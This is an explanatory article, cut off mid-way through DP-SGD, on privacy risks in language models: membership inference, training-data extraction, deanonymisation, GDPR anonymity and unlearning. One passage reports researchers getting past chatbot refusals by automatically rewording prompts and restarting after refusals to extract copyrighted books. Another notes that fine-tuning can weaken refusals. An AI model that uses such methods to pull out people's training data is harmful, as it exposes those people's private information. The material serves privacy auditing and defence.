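A model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised until they reached this capacity. With still more data, they memorised less about particular examples and generalised more.

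At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could memorise about 450 megabytes. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of roughly that size from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so it would have less than a thousandth of a bit of storage per token. A model like this can memorise only a tiny part of its training data, so it matters which part.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorised text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the text that came before it. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length adds a roughly constant amount of memorised text.

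A rare record has few copies, which makes it harder to memorise. But it is also unlike everything else in the data, so whatever the model has learned about it probably came from the record itself. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early language model, that each appeared in just one training document, though that document may have repeated the passage. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that the records they could most confidently identify as training data tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words, as a long letter about a rare disease would.

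### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker normally has the record already, or a good guess at it, so a successful attack reveals only that the model was trained on it, but that can be sensitive. If the hospital had fine-tuned its assistant only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who could show that a neighbour's letter was in the data would have learned the neighbour's diagnosis.

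The best-known attack is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). It compares two possible worlds, one in which the developer trained the model on the record and one in which the developer did not. In its full form it has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many "reference models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
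2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the record, meaning its prediction error, and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the record and another to the rest.
3. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the same record.
4. The attacker computes how much better the first curve explains that loss than the second:

Λ = p(loss | record in the training data) / p(loss | record not in the training data)

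If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same measurement identifies more members at the same rate of false alarms, if the two curves are accurate.

Suppose the loss on a patient's letter averages 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The hospital's model has a loss of 2.1. This gives Λ ≈ 2.7, so the result is 2.7 times as likely if the letter was in the training data, which is weak evidence that it was. If the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that the hospital had used the letter, the chance is now about 2.7%.

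### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker has letters about 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 100 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about half of the people it flags are members. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the attack would flag 990 non-members, and only about 9% of the people it flagged would be members.

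Average accuracy hides all of this. The attack with the lower false-positive rate is correct for 99,001 of the 100,000 people. A program that always answered "not in the data" would be correct for 99,000 and reveal nothing. For 100 patients, the attack raises the odds of being in the data from one in a hundred to about even.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. If an employee already thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague's letter was in the data, the same positive result would be right about 99% of the time.

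Researchers often report another average, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing attacks, but an attack with a respectable AUC can still reliably identify almost no members.

### How well the attack works on language models

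Many early reports of successful membership inference attacks on large language models were unreliable. Researchers often used documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The two sets differ in topic and style, so a program can separate them without using the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs outperformed the published attacks on several of these benchmarks.

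Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by training more than 4,000 models of their own, each on a random half of a large collection of web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and most attacks used 128 reference models. When each model made one pass through an amount of text suited to its size, LiRA's highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, it was 0.553, barely better than guessing.

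The attack was stronger when models were trained on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset, the attack's AUC was 0.620. When they trained it for two passes over half of the data, the AUC rose to 0.744. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

These results are a rough upper limit on how well weaker attacks would work on the same models, because few attackers could train 128 copies of a large model. They are less informative about today's commercial models, which are much bigger. The result for an individual record could also change with the order of the training data.

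A hospital that fine-tunes a model may be more exposed than a developer that pre-trains one, because it may train several times on a small dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one dataset, the attack correctly identified 19.8% of the fine-tuning examples at a 1% false-positive rate. On another, it identified 2.6% at the 0.1% rate used in the example above. Attacks without a reference model did little better than chance.

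The hospital could watch for the problem by comparing the model's loss on its training letters with its loss on similar letters kept out of training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of these losses is strongly related to the attack's success. The paper covers models that assign labels, so for a language model the ratio is probably best treated as a warning sign.

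### A controlled test on OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues ran perhaps the cleanest test on a released language model, OLMo 2 1B, whose training data and data order the Allen Institute had published. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of its training before the chat stage, replacing about 0.2% of the pieces of text with their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. The institute's own model was trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it was a better reference for comparison than any real attacker would have.

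For new documents inserted once into the training data, the attack had an AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of them at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. A refined score raised these detection rates to 8.8% and 2.9%. If only 0.2% of the candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 that the basic attack flagged at the 1% false-positive rate would have been false alarms.

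Several details are less reassuring for the hospital:

- Repetition helped a great deal. For scientific papers inserted eight times, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 79%, against 6% for papers inserted once. These are rough figures, since there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.
- When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and formulaic. Many discharge letters are too.
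- Evidence accumulated across documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A patient with dozens of letters may therefore be easier to identify than a patient with one, if the attacker has suitable letters for comparison.
- The usual later training, which turns a model into a chatbot, left 89% of the average effect in place.

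More training on other text weakened the traces. Documents inserted early in the run had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end of training.

The experiment also showed how someone could wrongly accuse a developer of training on a particular document. The new model became better at predicting scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted, because it had trained on other papers. This improvement was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. Likewise, if the hospital's assistant predicts a patient's letter unusually well, it may have trained only on other letters from the same clinic.

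### From membership to extraction

Data extraction means recovering training data from a model's outputs. The attacker does not need to have the record already, so a successful extraction reveals much more than membership inference does, but it is also harder. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Results on membership inference do not predict results on extraction, or the reverse, so the hospital has to test for both.

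Researchers also have to rule out coincidence, since any fluent model will sometimes produce a common phrase that is also in its training data. They usually require an exact or nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the first large extraction from a commercial chatbot. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after several hundred repetitions it drifted into other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction came directly from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a later summary by one of the researchers, ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use. That ratio does not mean that it did so often, but the attack shows that training a model to behave as an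 assistant can hide memorised text without removing it.

Testing one model with one kind of prompt can miss much of the text an attacker could extract. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) considers an attacker who tries several prompts, model sizes and earlier versions of a model. Each revealed somewhat different text, and combining them let the attacker recover up to twice as much. The increase persisted even when the developer had removed duplicates from the training data.

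### Books recovered from open models

Much recent research on extraction has used books, because authors are suing AI developers over copyright. Books are also convenient because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took a passage of 100 tokens at each position, and gave the model the first 50. With access to the weights, they could calculate the probability of the next 50 exactly, without sampling thousands of outputs:

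p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. Even if the model gives every token a 90% probability, the product, p, is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books by this measure. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. An average across all 200 books would have hidden this, just as an average leakage rate across patients could hide a patient whose entire record is recoverable.

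### Books recovered from commercial services

Commercial chatbots have protections that a downloaded model lacks, such as training to refuse certain requests and filters on the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers automatically varied the wording of the request until one version worked.

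They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. As a control, they tried the attack on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. It failed at the first step, as expected. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Did they have to bypass a refusal? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
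|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly report the best single run. Extraction also worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but they recovered more by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorised the rest.

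Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. They report acknowledgements from the first three and mention none from xAI. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though this may have been a coincidence, since companies routinely retire old models. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems.

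The results are hard to reconcile with Google's 2023 statement that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Google's model reproduced a 9,070-word passage almost exactly after receiving only the book's opening, so it must have stored that passage in some form.

### A dispute over fine-tuning

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text led them to reproduce copyrighted books from their earlier training. The test covered 81 books by 47 authors. Even when the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, they reportedly reproduced over 80% of some books by unrelated authors, with single passages of more than 460 words.

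Cooper argues that the coverage figures are invalid. The metric counts any run of five matching words, far below the usual minimum of about 37. The researchers divided each book into excerpts and had the model write 100 versions of each, producing about 100 times as much text as the book contains. With that much text about the same plot, many five-word matches could arise by chance. The prompts also contain detailed summaries that may give away the original wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper thinks more indirect hints could remain. The researchers also reported no control to show how many matches were false.

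Cooper co-authored both book studies above, so he has a stake in how the field measures memorisation. His objection still seems right, and a test on books published after the models were trained would show how large the error is. He accepts that the passages of several hundred words are genuine, and that fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text that it otherwise would not. This matters to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because a customer may be able to weaken the refusals that protect other people's data.

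### What this means for patient records

Famous novels are a poor guide to how often a model will leak a patient's letter. Many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are online, whereas a letter may occur only once in the training data. But if doctors copy yesterday's medical note into today's, the same paragraph about a patient may occur dozens of times. A hospital should look for these near-identical notes before fine-tuning, because a program that removes only identical files will miss them.

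The 50-token standard is also too strict for much personal information. A phone number takes up only a few tokens, but the chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion, so a model that produces the right one has almost certainly memorised it. A model that correctly says a patient has asthma, however, might do so by chance or by inferring it from the patient's other details, which is a separate privacy problem.

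The hospital could get clearer evidence by borrowing the coin-flip design from the OLMo 2 experiment. Before fine-tuning, staff would write pairs of letters about fictional patients, with invented names and phone numbers. They would add one randomly chosen letter from each pair to the training data and hold back the other. Testers would then try to extract the invented details. If the model produced phone numbers from the added letters and none from the others, the hospital would know that the model leaks, without having exposed a real patient. Staff could add some letters once and others ten times to see how much repetition affects leakage. A test that found no leaks would cover only the attacks the testers tried, whereas differential privacy also limits what future attacks can reveal about any one patient.

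## When data or a model counts as anonymous

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous if someone can still work out who the people are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. An organisation can therefore share anonymous data, keep it indefinitely and train models on it without meeting the GDPR's requirements.

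Pseudonymous data has codes in place of names, and somebody, usually the organisation that collected it, can link the codes back to people. "De-identified" is a looser term, usually for data with names, addresses and similar details removed. The remaining facts may still identify people.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, is revising its advice on anonymisation. In a July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), it warns organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A person is identifiable, even without a name, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

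### What remains after the names are gone

Suppose the imaginary hospital publishes six records without names. The fourth column shows a coarser description that the hospital could publish instead of the first three columns.

| Sex | Year of birth | Postcode | Coarser description | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1951 | 4021 | F, 1950s, 402x | Asthma |
| F | 1954 | 4027 | F, 1950s, 402x | Diabetes |
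| F | 1958 | 4023 | F, 1950s, 402x | Heart failure |
| M | 1983 | 4036 | M, 1980s, 403x | HIV |
| M | 1985 | 4031 | M, 1980s, 403x | HIV |
| M | 1989 | 4038 | M, 1980s, 403x | HIV |

No two patients in the table share a sex, year of birth and postcode. A neighbour who knows that the table includes a man born in 1985 who lives in postcode 4031 can read his diagnosis in the fifth row. Researchers call such facts quasi-identifiers because none identifies a person alone, but a combination often does. A stranger could find the man's name in any other list that gives names alongside the same facts, such as a staff directory.

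Computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The figure is high because few people in a postal district share both a birth date and a gender. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations. If each of a district's 10,000 residents were equally likely to have any of them, about 84% would share their combination with nobody. If the data gave only the year of birth, there would be 160 combinations, with about 62 people in each.

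Narayanan and Shmatikov later showed that a dataset can identify people even if it contains no demographic facts. A long enough list of someone's film ratings, for example, is distinctive. Netflix had released its customers' ratings without names for a competition, and the researchers matched some of these customers to public profiles on the film website IMDb using only a handful of preferences. Their method gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and accepted the best match only if it was good enough.

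### k-anonymity and its limits

In a k-anonymous table, at least k people share each combination of quasi-identifiers. With exact years and postcodes, the hospital's table has k = 1. With the coarser descriptions, it has two groups of three, so k = 3.

The neighbour now finds three matching rows and can't tell which is the right one. But all three men have HIV, so he learns the diagnosis anyway.

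The two stricter measures in NIST's Playbook address this problem. l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different sensitive values. The women's group has three and the men's has one, so the men's group fails when l = 2. But a group of 100 men would pass if 99 had HIV and one had asthma. t-closeness therefore requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. In the example, half of the patients have HIV but all of the men do, so the men's group would fail any strict limit. But if every group looks like the whole table, a researcher can't learn how diagnoses vary with age or sex.

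The EDPB proposes three criteria in its draft guidelines. Data is anonymous if nobody can isolate a unique record, link the data to other information about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. If the data fails any of these criteria, the organisation has to investigate further before it can call the data anonymous.

The coarser table shows why one criterion is not enough. The isolation criterion covers every attribute, including the diagnosis, and the three women's records fail it because each has a different diagnosis. The three men's records pass because they are identical, but they fail the inference criterion because they share a diagnosis. The EDPB notes that someone can draw an inference without finding the exact record, particularly when one value dominates the matching records.

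### Inferring traits from ordinary text

k-anonymity works for tables but not for prose such as the hospital's discharge letters. Until recently, however, prose was tedious to exploit. An investigator had to read it, notice the clues and look for other sources that matched them.

According to Lermen and colleagues, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from people's online posts with high accuracy. This is different from leaking training data, because the clues are in the text that the attacker gives the model. Suppose a patient writes to the hospital's portal that a tram strike made her late for her night shift and that her daughter has just finished school. She has given a good indication of her city, working hours and age without stating them.

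### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues went beyond inferring traits and tried to identify people. They searched for the accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches. Before the test, the researchers used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

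For each person, a language model summarised what the profile or posts revealed. Software converted the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then selected the 100 candidates with the nearest embeddings. A second model selected the most likely candidate or selected none. A stronger model then checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

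Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of people with a matching account whom the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who guesses only when the confidence score is high gets higher precision but lower recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
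| Embeddings, then reasoning by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method identified about 445 of the 987 people (45.1%). Having more candidates protected people less than one might expect. In a separate test at 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 45% with a million. The exact figures depend on the set-up, since recall at 99% precision was only 33.0% in this second test with all 89,000 candidates, compared with 45.1% in the first.

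The amount a person writes matters more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film community and more specialised ones, then tried to match the two halves. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How far to trust these figures

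Every person in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. A real attacker often looks for someone who isn't there, and each such search is a chance to accuse a stranger. Lermen and colleagues express this as follows:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, and TPR is the recall. FMR is how often the attacker picks the wrong account for someone who has a match. FPIR is how often the attacker picks any account for someone who has none. If recall is 40% and both error rates are 1%, precision is 98% when everyone has a match but 29% when only one person in 100 does.

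Lermen and colleagues estimate that on Reddit, their attack could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a true match. That estimate looks fragile because it depends on the attack making at most about one false match per million people without a true match. They tested only about 5,000 such people, too few to establish a rate that low even if the attack made no false matches.

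Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the LinkedIn test were also probably easier to find than most, because they had never tried to hide. Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. Their paper cites one study in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, and another in which commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records left enough clues to infer sensitive attributes.

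One dataset that Lermen and colleagues tested had been redacted to protect real people. It contained interviews that Anthropic, an AI developer, had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. They gave an AI agent with web search the 33 interviews that discussed past research. By their own judgement, it named nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly, though they could not fully verify the matches. In a similar test on Hacker News users, the agent named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly.

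Each search in these agent tests cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but few people would have paid an investigator to look into thousands of strangers. AI companies also have difficulty blocking such searches, because each step (summarising, searching and ranking) looks like ordinary work. Before releasing "de-identified" letters, the hospital could run this kind of attack on a sample of them, using a model on its own servers.

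### One dataset, two legal answers

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent some of them, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's institutions, that the SRB had not told them about the transfer.

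The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, since pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But this did not excuse the SRB, because its duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected their comments. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

The ruling interprets the regulation for EU institutions, and the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. If the hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, whether the institute holds personal data depends on its ability to identify patients. If the hospital sends them to a contractor that works on its instructions, the hospital's ability counts instead, so the contractor can't claim that the data is anonymous. The institute also holds personal data if it is reasonably likely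 to pass the records to someone who might be able to identify the patients.

The risk of identification has to be insignificant, though not zero, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives the example of an institute with a table like the hospital's. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and postcode, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the record to that patient. The institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table would know who was in it. The hospital could less easily conclude this if it published its table, since neighbours and relatives often know who has been a patient.

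An organisation can argue that identifying people would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, but this argument is weaker when a search costs a few dollars. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost further. Data that was anonymous in 2020 may not be anonymous now, even if it is unchanged, and the EDPB advises organisations to reassess their data periodically.

### Proposals to change the definition

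The European Commission has proposed writing a narrower version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. Under the proposed text, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, and it would not become personal "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could. The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reprints the wording.

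The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the Commission's wording would narrow the definition further than the Court had. The National Law Review article disagrees with their reading of the judgment. The difference matters when one organization passes data to another. Under the Commission's wording, a data broker that couldn't identify anyone in its data might escape the GDPR even if it expected to sell the data to a company that could.

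The member states have since rejected the redefinition. On 21 October 2026 their negotiating body, the Council of the EU, agreed a position that keeps the current definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two agree on a text, the existing definition and the SRB ruling apply.

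### When a trained model is anonymous

A model's weights are also data, so the hospital has to ask whether they are personal data about the patients whose letters it used. Ireland's regulator put the general question to the EDPB in 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer is that a model trained on personal data may be anonymous but is not automatically so. Two things must both be insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

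- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it from the model's answers, whether deliberately or by accident.

Some models are not anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators assess other models case by case, considering everyone who might gain access, including people without authorization. A model that anyone can download has to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can query. The hospital therefore has to consider what a thief could do with the weights as well as what patients could do through the portal.

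The words "every person" make the test demanding, since a model fails it if even one patient's letter is recoverable.

The EDPB expects evidence about how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether it used protective methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks. It accepts that a good test result shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the hospital's documentation didn't support its claim of anonymity, a regulator could find that it had breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

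Under the opinion, if the original developer used personal data unlawfully and some of it remains in the weights, regulators will consider whether the hospital made appropriate checks before using the model it downloaded. If the developer made the model anonymous before the hospital used it, the developer's breach should not make the hospital's use unlawful.

### Whether models hold personal data at all

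Some people argue that a model never holds personal data, however it was trained. Unlike a patient database, a model has no row for each person that someone could look up or delete. Its weights describe statistical relationships between pieces of words, and each weight reflects a vast number of documents. When a model gives someone's date of birth, it may be guessing. Storage limits support part of this argument, because a large pre-trained model can't retain most of its training data. The EDPB itself accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate directly.

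The counterargument is that how a model stores information doesn't matter if someone can extract it. Like a model, a compressed file has no readable rows, but it still contains records. Researchers have recovered passages thousands of words long from commercial models, far too long to be explained by guessing. The EDPB cites extraction research of this kind and concludes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

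This reply refutes the claim that no model holds personal data, but it does not show that every model holds data about everyone in its training set. If a person's details appeared only once among trillions of words, the model more likely holds no data about them. It is hard for a developer to show that this is true of everyone in the training set, because its tests can cover only some people and some attacks.

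### What an erasure request means for a model

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to erase her letters. The hospital may have a legal duty to keep her medical record, but that would not obviously justify keeping the letters in a training set. It can delete them from the training files and the chat logs. It must also deal with the assistant's weights, unless the assistant is anonymous with respect to her and so contains none of her personal data.

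A filter that blocks a person's name is quick to add, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The EDPB similarly notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain data through queries, but may do nothing to stop someone who has the model itself. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model.

**Exact unlearning** produces a model that is statistically the same as one trained without the patient's letters. If A is the training procedure, D the full dataset and r her letters, the result must have the same distribution as A(D without r). The obvious method is to retrain without the letters. Repeating the pre-training of a large model for one person would be far too expensive, but the hospital only fine-tuned a downloaded model, so it can repeat the fine-tuning from the original download without her letters. It could do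 this once a quarter for everyone who has asked, though her data would stay in use until the next run.

A developer can reduce the retraining needed to erase data by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If all of a patient's letters are in one part, erasing them means retraining only one of the 20 models. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate, because 20 requests from random patients would affect about 13 parts. Each model also learns from less data, and the developer has to run all 20 models to answer one question.

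**Approximate unlearning** adjusts the existing weights instead. A common method reverses the usual training step on the patient's letters, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them, and trains normally on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the result may only resemble a model that never saw the letters. Some methods put a mathematical limit on how much the two models can differ, but usually under assumptions that large language models do not meet.

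Raising the loss too far can also expose a record. In the earlier membership inference example, a patient's letter had an average loss of 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.4 in models trained without it. Raising the loss to 4.0 would make the letter stand out again, because the model would be unusually bad at predicting it. The right target is 2.4, but the hospital can't know that figure precisely unless it trains a model without the letter, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

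### What audits of unlearning find

The best audit compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. Auditors try to extract the deleted text from both models and run membership inference on both. If the attacks succeed more often on the unlearned model, some trace of the data remains.

Audits of approximate unlearning methods have often found such traces. A model may no longer answer the developer's test question but still answer a reworded version. A little further fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated text, can also bring back material that seemed to have gone. Researchers have likewise found that fine-tuning drew out text from memorised books that the models would not otherwise produce. These findings suggest that unlearning sometimes suppresses an answer without removing the information behind it.

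The patients who ask for erasure may be the ones with the most unusual records, so auditors should report the worst cases as well as the average.

Deleting one document may not remove the information in it. If a doctor copied a paragraph from the patient's letter into a later note, the hospital has to find that note too, and the family history in her sister's record may mention the same illness. If the hospital has published a model's weights, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so it would need to deal with erasure requests before releasing a model as well as afterwards.

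## Technologies that limit what can be learned about people

Removing a patient's data from a finished model is expensive or unreliable. A developer can instead limit how much the model learns about any one patient, mainly by using differential privacy. Differential privacy doesn't protect the original records while an organisation stores, shares or processes them. Federated learning and secure aggregation help protect those records when several organisations train a model together, and confidential computing and homomorphic encryption help when the data has to go to someone else's computer.

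### The definition of differential privacy

Take two datasets that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular person's data. A differentially private algorithm gives similar results on both, so the results reveal little about whether the person was there. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs. The symbols mean the following:

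- M is the whole procedure, including its random choices. For a language model, M is the training run and its output is the weights.
- D and D′ are the two datasets. The inequality must hold whichever of them includes the person.
- S is any set of outputs that someone might care about, such as all the models that would correctly complete a patient's phone number.
- Pr is the probability that the output falls in S, given M's random choices.
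- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, one can be at most about 11% higher than the other. If ε is 2, it can be 7.4 times as high, and if ε is 8, nearly 3,000 times.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit set by ε.

δ has to be very small. Suppose an algorithm published each patient's full record with probability δ and otherwise published nothing. It would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, but with 100,000 patients and δ = 1/100,000 it would publish one record on average. Developers therefore usually want δ to be well below one divided by the number of records.

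*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, explains that any privacy harm to a person from a differentially private analysis could have happened even if that person had not contributed data. Others may still learn something about the person from the results. If a hospital's records show that a drug damages the kidneys, an insurer can apply that finding to everyone who takes the drug, whether or not they were in the data.

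A count shows how random noise provides the guarantee. Suppose the imaginary hospital publishes how many of its patients have HIV, and a relative already knows the status of every patient except one. If the count is exact, the relative can work out the last patient's status by subtraction. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can hide that change by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published figure will be off by about 2 on average. An error that size hardly matters for a count of 412 but makes a count of 3 almost useless.

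*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists post-processing and composition among the core properties of differential privacy. Post-processing means nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the output alone. Patients could therefore query a private model a million times without increasing ε. Composition means the privacy losses from separate releases add up. If the hospital retrained its assistant every quarter to honour erasure requests, with ε = 2 each time, the combined ε for patients whose letters stayed in the data could reach 8 after a year.

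### How private training works

Most private training uses a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

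1. The program chooses a batch at random, including each example independently with a small fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length ‖gᵢ‖ is greater than a limit C, the program scales it down to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
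5. It divides the result by the expected batch size B and updates the weights.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

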